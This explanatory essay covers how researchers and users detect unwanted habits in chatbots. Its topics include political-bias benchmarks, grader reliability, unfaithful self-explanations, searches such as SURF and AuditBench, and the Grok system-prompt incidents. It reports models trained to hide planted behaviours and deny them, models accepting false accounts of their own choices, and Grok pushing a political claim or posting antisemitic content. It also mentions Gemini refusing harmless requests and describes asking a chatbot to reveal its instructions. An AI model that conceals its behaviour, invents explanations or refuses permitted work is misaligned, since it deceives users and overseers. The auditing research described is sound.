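Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic regards these four as similar. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. That makes the comparison with GPT-5 somewhat unfair, although Gemini also lacked a system prompt and scored highest. TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially, it promises* reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus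 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even-handedness is worth measuring because users who hold different opinions deserve equally good help. But most of the requests in this test tell the model which side to take, so a high score is little evidence of how the model behaves when the user doesn't specify one. A model could write equally good essays for and against a carbon tax on request, yet praise the tax whenever a user asked for an essay about it without naming a side. IssueBench would detect that default, while a test of paired requests could miss it.

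The share of answers that acknowledged opposing views was much lower, at 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5. It is unclear whether a higher share would be better, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it. Röttger and colleagues treat such hedging as a mild failure to follow instructions.

### How far to trust the graders

All of these results depend on grader models, because three million essays are too many for people to read. Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade a sample of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

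High agreement shows that graders apply a rule consistently, but not that they apply it correctly. If models share a political lean, they may also apply the same standard of balance, and two model graders would then make the same mistake. Human graders may disagree more in part because their politics differ, in which case some of their disagreement is useful information.

Graders can also interpret the same rule differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, used as graders, differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes marked a pair as even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such differences could change a ranking, even if the graders agree on most pairs.

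The most useful check on a grader is to compare its labels with people's labels on a sample of answers, as in IssueBench. On political topics, those people should come from both sides and shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. It would also help to give the grader matching answers from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against gun control, and see whether it judges them equally severely. Neither check requires many answers, and a grader that fails the second one can't be trusted to compare left-leaning answers with right-leaning ones.

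### What neutral should mean

Even with better graders, evaluators would still have to decide what counts as political bias. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, and the main proposed definitions conflict.

Treating both sides equally suits a product used by people of every party, because it leaves the judgement to the reader and the company doesn't have to decide who is right. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. But it is hard to decide which views deserve equal treatment. When the Post asked six models about conquering new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, so it would rank first on that question under a strict standard of balance.

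Other people would judge answers by the evidence first. An answer that gives equal space to a well-supported claim and a discredited one misleads readers, even if it looks fair. The Decoder objects to sorting answers into left and right partly because some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus. Timoneda's climate questions followed this standard, since they had the same correct answer for every user.

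But few political questions are purely factual. Evidence can show how much a tariff raises prices, but not how much people should be willing to pay to keep a factory open. A model that defers to experts on the second kind of question may pick up the experts' politics along with their knowledge. Röttger and colleagues also cite research in which models trained to be truthful leaned left. This could mean that the facts supported left-wing positions on the questions tested, or that the training rewarded something besides truth.

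The case for having chatbots match public opinion is democratic. A handful of companies write the rules for chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, and it seems wrong for those chatbots to keep arguing for minority views. Surveys also provide a standard the companies don't control. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against the death penalty in the Post's test, though The Decoder notes that a majority of Americans have supported it for decades.

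This standard depends heavily on which public one chooses. The LessWrong essay points out that conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept publicly funded healthcare, which counts as a left-wing position in the United States. Public opinion also changes, so a model could become biased by this standard even if its answers stayed the same. And a majority can be wrong about a fact, so this is a poor standard for questions that evidence can answer.

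Finally, researchers can ask readers whether an answer is slanted. Readers are the people slant affects, and they can object to an omission or a tone that no grading rule mentions. When Republicans and Democrats both see an answer as left-leaning, as they often did in the Stanford survey, a company can't easily dismiss the complaint as partisan. But readers often miss slant on unfamiliar subjects, and a bland answer can satisfy all of them while leaving out something important.

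No single standard works for every question. Evidence seems to be the best standard when a question has a factual answer, and balance when people agree on the facts but want different things. Researchers can use opinion surveys to help decide which views are common enough to include, and can ask readers from different political parties to check the result. People will still disagree about which questions are factual, but those disagreements are more specific.

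An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires the AI systems the US government uses to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Schaul). The phrase doesn't settle whether a model should present both sides of a question when the evidence favours one. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that October that it wasn't clear how companies could comply with the order.

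The order could also push developers in one direction. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that trust would suffer if developers made their models more conservative to please officials. Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the shift in Washington. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms, says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* that companies should be clear about their current values "so that when we are using them we know what we are using".

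## Searching for additions nobody has listed

The tests described so far count something chosen in advance, such as warnings about fear of water or essays in favour of a carbon tax, so they can't find a habit that nobody has thought to count. People look for such habits in several ways, from asking the chatbot a question to running automated searches over thousands of prompts. The simpler methods produce only suspicions, which still need to be checked with repeated and paired tests.

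### Asking the chatbot why

If the user who received the swimming advice asks, "Why did you say that older beginners are afraid of the water?", the chatbot will almost certainly give a sensible reason. It might say that fear is a common obstacle at that age, but that may have nothing to do with why the sentence appeared.

A model's explanation of its answer is new text, written after the model reads the whole conversation, including the request to explain. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers "7". If the user repeats the game with random word choice switched off until that last answer, every game is identical up to that point. The final answers can still differ, so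 the 7 can't reflect a choice the model made at the start of the game. A chatbot can likewise make up a reason when somebody asks for one, though the argument doesn't show that it always does.

Explanations can also change from one attempt to the next, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If a chatbot gives three different reasons for the same sentence in three attempts, the user has little basis for believing any of them.

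Leading questions can make a model's answers less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two answers, then told them they had preferred the other one and asked them to elaborate. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim, but the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 dismissed an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised the same answer as focused and clear.

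Some of the models that resisted seem to have done so by rereading their own reasons. When Wu had them first give a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. In a separate test, Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, and the median model did so 91.4% of the time. In a similar task, 50 people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A user who asks "Did you add that because you think old people are timid?" may therefore get a yes whether or not that was the reason.

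A model's frank admission isn't good evidence of insight. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, then gave them the correct answers and asked what had led to their guesses. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. Yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six in the basic version of the task, at 23% where random guessing would give 33%, and the highest average confidence, at 88%. Three texts are too few to show how common this is.

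Self-explanations aren't worthless, though. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models two-way decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the first decision. The researchers calculated:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

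If the predictions were right 80% of the time without the explanations and 84% with them, the explanations would have eliminated a fifth of the errors, a gain of 20% (0.04 / 0.20). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

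A user can test a chatbot's explanation in the same way. If the chatbot attributes its remark about fear to the mother's age, the user can change her age from 70 to 30 in new conversations and check whether the remark appears less often.

It may also help to paste the answer into a new conversation, present it as somebody else's work, and ask which parts the request didn't need. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an answer labelled as their own, but not to one labelled as another model's. The experiment didn't involve criticising advice, so the benefit is a guess.

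### Influences the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, but it can also omit something that affected the result. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for such omissions. The search was tested on seven models and three decisions: whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university.

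1. A language model reads 30 of the inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes concepts that might affect the decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. For each concept, it writes instructions for adding the concept to an application and for removing it. A grader model discards concepts whose edits would change too much else, which eliminated 42% of the candidates.
3. The tested model decides on both versions of each application. The researchers look at the pairs in which the decision flips.
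4. A statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the flips favour one version. If 70 of 100 flips favoured the formally written application and 30 the informal one, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.
5. A grader model checks whether the written reasoning cites the concept as a reason. The researchers flag a concept if its effect is significant and the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs.

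To limit false alarms, the researchers divided the 5% threshold by the number of concepts. They also tested in stages and dropped unpromising concepts early, which cut the cost by about a third.

Some of the concepts they flagged were:

| Version favoured | Task | Models | Rise in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Female candidate | Hiring | Five of the seven | 2.8 to 5.1 |
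| Proficient English | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 and 4.4 |
| Minority religion | Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

Earlier researchers had already found the gender effect in hiring by testing the same résumés by hand. The language and formality effects are better examples of what an automated search adds, because few people would have thought to test them. The job description didn't mention Spanish or any other language. These effects appeared in only a few models and didn't carry over consistently from one task to another.

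The method is fairly good at finding biases that the researchers planted. They gave Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to favour or disfavour certain applicants without saying so, and the search detected 85% of these biases. It also correctly excluded every bias that the model was told to state openly. In five repeated searches on Gemma 3 12B, the gender effect appeared every time and the effect of proficient English appeared four times.

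A model with no flagged concepts can still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in university admissions, largely because its reasoning often mentioned race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the grader sometimes counted a mention of a concept as a reason for the decision. The search also can't find a concept that the first model didn't propose.

All three tasks end in a yes-or-no decision, so applying the results to ordinary chat is an inference. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest replacing the decision with a quality score or a count of mentions, but they didn't test this on free text. One of their examples suggests how such an influence might affect an answer's wording. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other,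 without citing religion in either.

A user can try a small version of this search by showing a chatbot only the swimming request and asking which details might change the advice. The chatbot might suggest the mother's age, the word "wants" or the fact that her daughter or son is asking. The user can then test the two or three most plausible suggestions with paired prompts.

### Words and phrases that appear too often

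Somebody with a batch of saved answers can search them without deciding beforehand what to look for, by listing the words and phrases that are much more common in the batch than in a comparison text. A short script can do the counting, and most chatbots can write one.

Counting the answers that contain a word is better than counting its total uses, because one answer that mentions goblins thirty times could make the word look like a widespread habit. Suppose a user has 100 stories by a chatbot and 100 by people, written to the same prompts. If a of the chatbot's stories and b of the people's stories contain a word, a simple ratio is (a + 0.5) / (b + 0.5). Adding 0.5 avoids dividing by zero. If the sets differ in size, the user should first convert the counts to shares. The invented counts below show how the ratio behaves.

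| Word | Chatbot's stories | People's stories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 22 | 2 | 9.0 |
| clockmaker | 3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| gentle | 42 | 6 | 6.5 |
| door | 71 | 68 | 1.0 |

"Clockmaker" ranks above "gentle", but it appears in only three stories. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 to 0 about a quarter of the time. The splits for "lighthouse" and "gentle" would almost never occur by chance. A sensible search therefore ignores words that appear in fewer than, say, ten answers and sorts the rest by ratio. A list of several thousand words will still include false alarms, so the user should choose suspects from half the answers and check them in the other half.

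Phrases of two to five words are often more revealing than single words. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". None of those words would stand out alone, but the phrase would rank at the top of a list. Closing offers such as "would you like me to" should be as easy to find.

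The comparison text has to cover the same requests. If the chatbot's answers are about swimming and the comparison text is a set of news articles, the list will consist of words like "pool", "water" and "instructor".

Sorting the list the other way shows the words that the chatbot uses unusually rarely, which is one of the few easy ways to find omissions. If people's stories often mention rent and the chatbot's almost never do, the gap is worth checking. The method is much worse at detecting differences in framing. Two summaries can use nearly the same words but leave different impressions because the words are in a different order, and a chatbot can express one idea in many ways.

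### Looking for annoyed users

Users' reactions can also suggest what to look for. OpenAI had reasoning models read real ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, and look for ones in which the user's mood got worse (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). These conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's Model Spec. The models then identified what had gone wrong and grouped similar problems.

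In one of the conversations, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer for eight turns in a row instead of taking the obvious next step. The user eventually told it to stop. Each offer would have seemed harmless in a single answer, so someone reading sentence by sentence might have missed the problem.

This method works best on additions that irritate people, because a slanted summary that reads as balanced gives nobody a reason to complain. Sheahan reports, however, that the models also found some problems that users didn't seem to notice. Only the company can search everybody's conversations, but a user can search their own history for phrases like "I didn't ask" or "just give me". They can also get ideas of what to look for from public lists such as *Rare LLM behaviours*, which includes the GPT-5 models' tendency to mention goblins.

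### SURF: a search for the prompts that trigger a behaviour

Saved answers show only how a chatbot responded to the requests people happened to make. SURF, a tool by Murray and colleagues, writes new requests and gradually concentrates on the kinds that produce a given unwanted behaviour. Because someone must first describe that behaviour, SURF mainly finds new triggers for it and is less likely to find behaviours nobody has thought of.

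1. The researcher writes a rubric that describes the behaviour and when it would be appropriate. For example, code is fine when the user wants code.
2. SURF starts with a large list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars". Murray and colleagues extracted theirs from the requests in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.
3. In each round, it typically creates 360 prompts. For each one it draws up to five attributes, and a language model writes a request that fits them all.
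4. The tested model answers, and a grader model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
5. SURF stores the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. The weight of an attribute is the sum of the scores of the stored prompts that contain it, and attributes with more weight are more likely to be drawn in the next round.

Suppose the store has room for only three prompts. After the first round, it contains a formally worded prompt that repeats the word "if" (score 90), a weather prompt that also repeats "if" (60), and another weather prompt (30). In the second round, a new formal prompt that repeats "if" scores 80 and replaces the one that scored 30.

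| Attribute | Weight after round 1 | Chance per draw | Weight after round 2 | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal wording | 90 | 27% | 90 + 80 = 170 | 37% |
| Repeats "if" | 90 + 60 = 150 | 45% | 90 + 60 + 80 = 230 | 50% |
| Weather | 60 + 30 = 90 | 27% | 60 | 13% |

The search now favours formal prompts that repeat "if". This doesn't show that either attribute causes the behaviour, because attributes that appear in the same prompts gain weight together. An attribute that no stored prompt contains has a weight of zero and can't be drawn again, so a search can settle on one kind of trigger and miss others. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel to get more variety.

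They tested models from four companies, along with Tülu 3. For each model and behaviour, they took 75 prompts from the end of the search and reported the share whose answers broke the rubric:

| Model | Unneeded code | Unwarranted contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 12% |
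| Grok 4.1 mini | 4% | 13% |

These percentages describe the worst prompts that SURF could find, not ordinary use. Fifteen searches of ten rounds each would try 54,000 prompts, and the 75 come from the worst of those. Haiku's 52% therefore doesn't mean that it wrongly contradicts half its users. The percentages don't rank the models precisely either, since a low one can mean that the search went badly.

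The zero for GPT-5.1, for example, doesn't mean that the model never adds unneeded code. Elsewhere in the paper, Murray and colleagues show it doing so, which the rubric forbids. A user wrote a few lines of everyday advice, such as to go for a walk if it's sunny and read a book if it's raining, and the model turned them into a Python program. That example may have come from a different search, or the grader may have judged it leniently.

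Murray and colleagues also tested whether the failures were flukes. They took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times and collected 100 answers to every version. The models still typically failed tens of percent of the time, except on prompts from the searches for unneeded mathematics, which had found few failures to begin with. Rewording reduced the average failure rate only slightly.

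An average can hide a strong effect of wording in particular cases. Haiku contradicted the researchers all 20 times they asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" A user who tried only the second wording would have missed the problem.

The main tests used the models without a system prompt. When the researchers added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, the failure rates dropped sharply but not to zero, so people who use the Claude app probably see fewer of these failures. SURF doesn't explain why a trigger works. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, to trace the failures SURF finds back to training data.

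A larger search, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026), catalogued over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six openly downloadable models. Some models made up a name for the user, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of answers to the prompts that triggered them, and others in nearly every answer.

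Chowdhury and colleagues warn that automated searches exploit gaps in a rubric. Their first self-harm grader, for instance, flagged advice to put ice on the skin. They had people read the transcripts the search found, and revised the rubric until the grader's labels consistently matched the readers'. Anyone who uses SURF should do the same, because a search that rewards high scores will also find responses that the grader scored highly by mistake.

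### Testing the search tools on planted habits

When a search finds nothing, the model may have no unwanted habits or the tool may have missed them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted habits in models and checked which tools found them. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Before that training, the models often confessed when asked. Because training can produce denials, a denial is poor evidence that a habit is absent.

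An investigator, the model Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator always had ordinary chat, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. There were 13 set-ups in all, including these:

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many pieces of plain text for the tested model to continue | 58.0% |
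| Another model sets up many conversations, and the tested model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many questions with the first words of the answer already filled in | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all have another model write a wide variety of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques helped no more than ordinary chat. This suggests that varied prompts matter more than any particular technique. A user can get this variety by asking a chatbot to write fifty very different test requests.

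Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The tools helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Commercial chatbots learn many of their habits this way, so the smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how the tools would perform on them.

How well each method worked also depended on the habit. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator discovered a planted concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 when it also had the Petri transcripts. For a habit of deferring to users, adding the transcripts raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41.

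Investigators could reliably find flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because the models showed both in everyday answers. This is encouraging for users without special tools, but the flattery result may overstate how well chat detects it. Most chatbots flatter people to some extent, so an investigator with ten guesses could name flattery for almost any of them and sometimes be right.

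A check from November 2026 raises a further doubt about some of the planted models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains a small part of a model on examples of a behaviour, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will learn it faster. To find clear cases for testing the method, the researchers checked 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to trigger it, and did so more often than the original Qwen3-14B by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points.

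Only seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed included flattery, self-promotion and deference to users. The smaller model may not have learned these behaviours well, or the original may already have flattered people so often that the planted version couldn't exceed it by enough. The check didn't cover the Llama models behind the success rates above, all of which showed their planted behaviour more than the original Llama did. But if some of them also showed it only faintly, that would explain part of a tool's apparent failure.

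## Checking whether the chatbot's instructions are the source

If a habit persists across repeated and paired tests, the system prompt is the easiest place to start looking for its source. A company can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and the change applies to every conversation in the product. Retraining a model takes much longer and affects every product that uses it. An outsider can look for signs of these differences.

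### Four signs, and how each can mislead

A habit that starts overnight suggests that somebody edited the prompt, but the company may instead have replaced the model without announcing it. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* traces ChatGPT's sudden burst of flattery in April 2025 to an unannounced model update. An old habit can also seem new because somebody has just posted a screenshot of it.

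Content that recurs in answers on unrelated topics is another sign that the system prompt is the source, because the prompt is part of the model's input whatever the user asks about. This sign is more reliable for specific content than for style, since a model can easily learn in training to open every answer with praise. Even specific content can have another cause. In 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its chatbot in which engineers had amplified the internal activity that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, although it had no instruction to do so.

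Most large AI companies also sell access to their models through a developer interface, where the customer writes the system prompt or leaves it out. If an addition appears in the app but not when the same model is used through this interface, something in the app is responsible. It could be the system prompt, memory, web search or a slightly different version of the model. If the addition appears in both, instructions could still be the source, because OpenAI may insert its own system messages into developers' requests, and the developers may not know about them.

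Finally, if an addition disappears as soon as the company edits the prompt, the old prompt may have caused it, but this evidence is limited because a new instruction can also suppress a habit that has another cause. The programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI on two faults in its Grok 4 model. When people asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When people asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for the views of xAI or Elon Musk. xAI changed the prompts to deal with both faults, although it said they came from web searches. OpenAI likewise told its coding tool Codex not to mention goblins, although the habit of mentioning them came from training.

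### The checks in order

The quick checks come first, and a user can stop as soon as one of them settles the matter.

1. Switch off memory, custom instructions and any chosen personality, and confirm that the habit is still there.
2. Search old conversations for the addition and note when it first appeared. Look for other users' reports and for news of a model release around that date.
3. Ask about ten unrelated subjects, each in a new conversation, and count how often the addition appears.
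4. Send the original request 20 times in the app and 20 times to the same model through the developer interface, with no system prompt and with web search off in both.
5. Read the published system prompt, if there is one. Look for a line that could produce the addition, and check when the company added it.
6. Put that line into the system prompt in the developer interface and send the request 20 more times. Then take it out and repeat.
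7. Repeat the original request after the company next changes the prompt or the model.

Suppose that 12 of 20 answers in a fitness app recommend an AI coaching tool, compared with 1 of 20 through the developer interface. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 1,000 times (Fisher's exact test), so the app is almost certainly adding something. If the recommendation returns when the user pastes a line from the app's published prompt into the developer interface, and disappears when they remove it, that line is enough to cause it.

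Step 6 is the most informative because the user changes the suspected cause directly, but it can't prove that the line was in use on the day of the first answer. If the company publishes no prompt, the user can test a guess, such as "Recommend AI tools where relevant". A guess that reproduces the content is much weaker evidence, because many different instructions would have the same effect.

People without access to the developer interface can skip steps 4 and 6, or compare the app with another app built on the same model. The second app has its own instructions, so this comparison is less precise.

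The user can also ask the chatbot to copy out its instructions. This is better than asking why it wrote something, because the system prompt is in the model's context and the model could in principle reproduce it. The model could also invent a plausible prompt. It is probably copying if it produces the same long passage word for word in five new conversations, but the user should disregard the answers if all five differ.

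### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies publicly to people who tag it on X, Musk's social network. On 14 May 2025, it began answering all sorts of questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers. The case is useful because there are accounts from observers, the company and the chatbot, and these accounts deserve different amounts of trust.

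Users and reporters saw the replies themselves. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one question was about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another was about a wrestling match. Others were about animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a reply to somebody who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok didn't mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", then added that South African courts and officials had described it as imagined. Wired's reporters found other replies that started on topic before changing the subject.

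CNBC reproduced the behaviour, so faked screenshots can't explain it. Within a few hours the remarks stopped, and somebody deleted many of the replies.

xAI commented late on Thursday. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", broke company policy and got round the usual review. xAI did not name the person or give the wording of the instruction. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock.

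Grok's own accounts are the least reliable. When CNBC asked, Grok denied having instructions to promote "white genocide". It told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that its prompt had changed, and gave her what it said was the new text. Both answers could be true, since an instruction to address a subject is not necessarily an instruction to promote a claim. But Platformer warns against believing the text Grok gave Tufekci, because chatbots often make such things up.

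Grok had described its instructions correctly once before. In February 2025, users who asked to see its reasoning found a reference to an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok's report became usable as evidence when Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had made the change and said the company had reversed it.

In May, an outsider could have reasonably suspected the system prompt before xAI commented. The remarks began suddenly, contained the same specific material whatever the question, and stopped within hours. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot very quickly, without regard for side effects, would edit its system prompt. Comparing the bot on X with Grok in another product would have strengthened the case, because xAI's explanation concerns only the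 prompt of the bot on X.

These checks can locate the source of an addition, but they can't identify who put it there or who approved it. The public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised, and the company had an obvious interest in presenting it as one person's misconduct.

### July 2025: more than one possible cause

The published prompts got their first serious test two months later. Over the weekend after 4 July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", if they were well substantiated. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that xAI removed the instruction that day.

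The end of the replies is only weak evidence that the published line caused them. The change was sudden and the line was quickly removed, but Grok also appeared to stop posting text that Tuesday afternoon, and on Wednesday Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. Removing the line, stopping text posts or replacing the model would each have ended the replies.

xAI later blamed different wording. Its explanation quoted a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for this text in the history of the prompts xAI had published and didn't find it. He thought the company should make the public copy update automatically, since it was evidently relying on somebody to do this by hand. A user who had found the published line and stopped searching would have had a plausible explanation, but not the one xAI gave.

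The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because neither line mentions Jews or Hitler. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models first learn from unfiltered online text, and that the new instructions seem to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic parts. Some users were also goading Grok, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts". The most likely explanation is that an instruction brought out material the model had learned in training, and users pushed it further.

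This differs from the May episode, when the instruction apparently supplied the subject. Step 6 can help tell the two situations apart. If a user puts the same line into several companies' models and only one produces the offensive material, the line alone doesn't explain it.

### An older case: Gemini's historical pictures

Instructions and training can both give a chatbot a sensible general rule that fails in particular cases. In February 2024, for example, Google's Gemini produced pictures that showed historical groups as racially diverse where this made no sense, such as German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google soon paused Gemini's ability to create pictures of people.

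Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google wanted the feature to work for people all over the world. Someone who asks for pictures of football players, or of a person walking a dog, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. Google had therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people, but did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. Raghavan also described a separate fault, in which the model became too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

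A request for a person walking a dog leaves ethnicity open, so the model has to use some default, and varying it is reasonable. A request for a German soldier in 1943 largely settles ethnicity. The rule should have applied only when the request and its context left the choice open. Without that condition, a default meant to fill gaps started to override what people had asked for.

A paired test can detect this kind of failure. The user asks for twenty pictures of "a soldier" and twenty of "a German soldier in 1943", then compares the mix of people in each set. If the mix is the same, the model is applying its default regardless of the request. The same test works for text. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it recommends seeing a doctor to somebody who has just described their doctor's advice.

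Raghavan's explanation doesn't make clear where Google had put the rule. "Tuning" usually means further training, but people also use it loosely for any adjustment, including instructions that software adds to a user's request. The odd results appeared across many historical subjects, which would fit either further training or added instructions.

### Looking an addition up in the published documents

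Published system prompts, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude can help to explain an addition. The Spec and the constitution mostly describe what the companies train their models to do, so a match in either suggests that the addition comes from deliberate training rather than from the system prompt.

xAI publishes prompts both for its Grok chat assistant and for the bot on X, and Anthropic publishes those for the Claude app. It helps to search them for the subject of an addition as well as for general rules, because prompts also contain small corrections. The writer Drew Breunig reviewed a 17,000-word prompt for Claude and found many "hotfixes", added to deal with problems discovered after release. One of them told Claude to recognise Trump as president, because its training data ended before he took office.

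Both companies' documents are fairly clear about moral remarks. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), 日本時事新聞's comparison of the August and October 2026 editions of the Model Spec, cites a new rule that the model must not turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. The rule concerns users who have said they want to learn a skill. The model may briefly mention that having the work done for them could conflict with that goal, then let them choose. In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith count it as a fault to moralise at people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

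Warnings are harder to judge by the documents. The new Model Spec allows the model to raise consequences a user may have overlooked. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of an angry email the user might regret sending. The model can help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made. Suggesting that the user wait until morning therefore fits the Spec, but refusing to write the email would not. Anthropic also wants to avoid needless caveats, and Askell and Carlsmith reject help that is "watered-down" or hedges everything.

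The two companies take similar positions on opinions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America adds that the request must be explicit, so the model shouldn't adopt a perspective based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. Anthropic asks Claude not to volunteer political opinions, much as a professional who deals with the public would avoid volunteering theirs.

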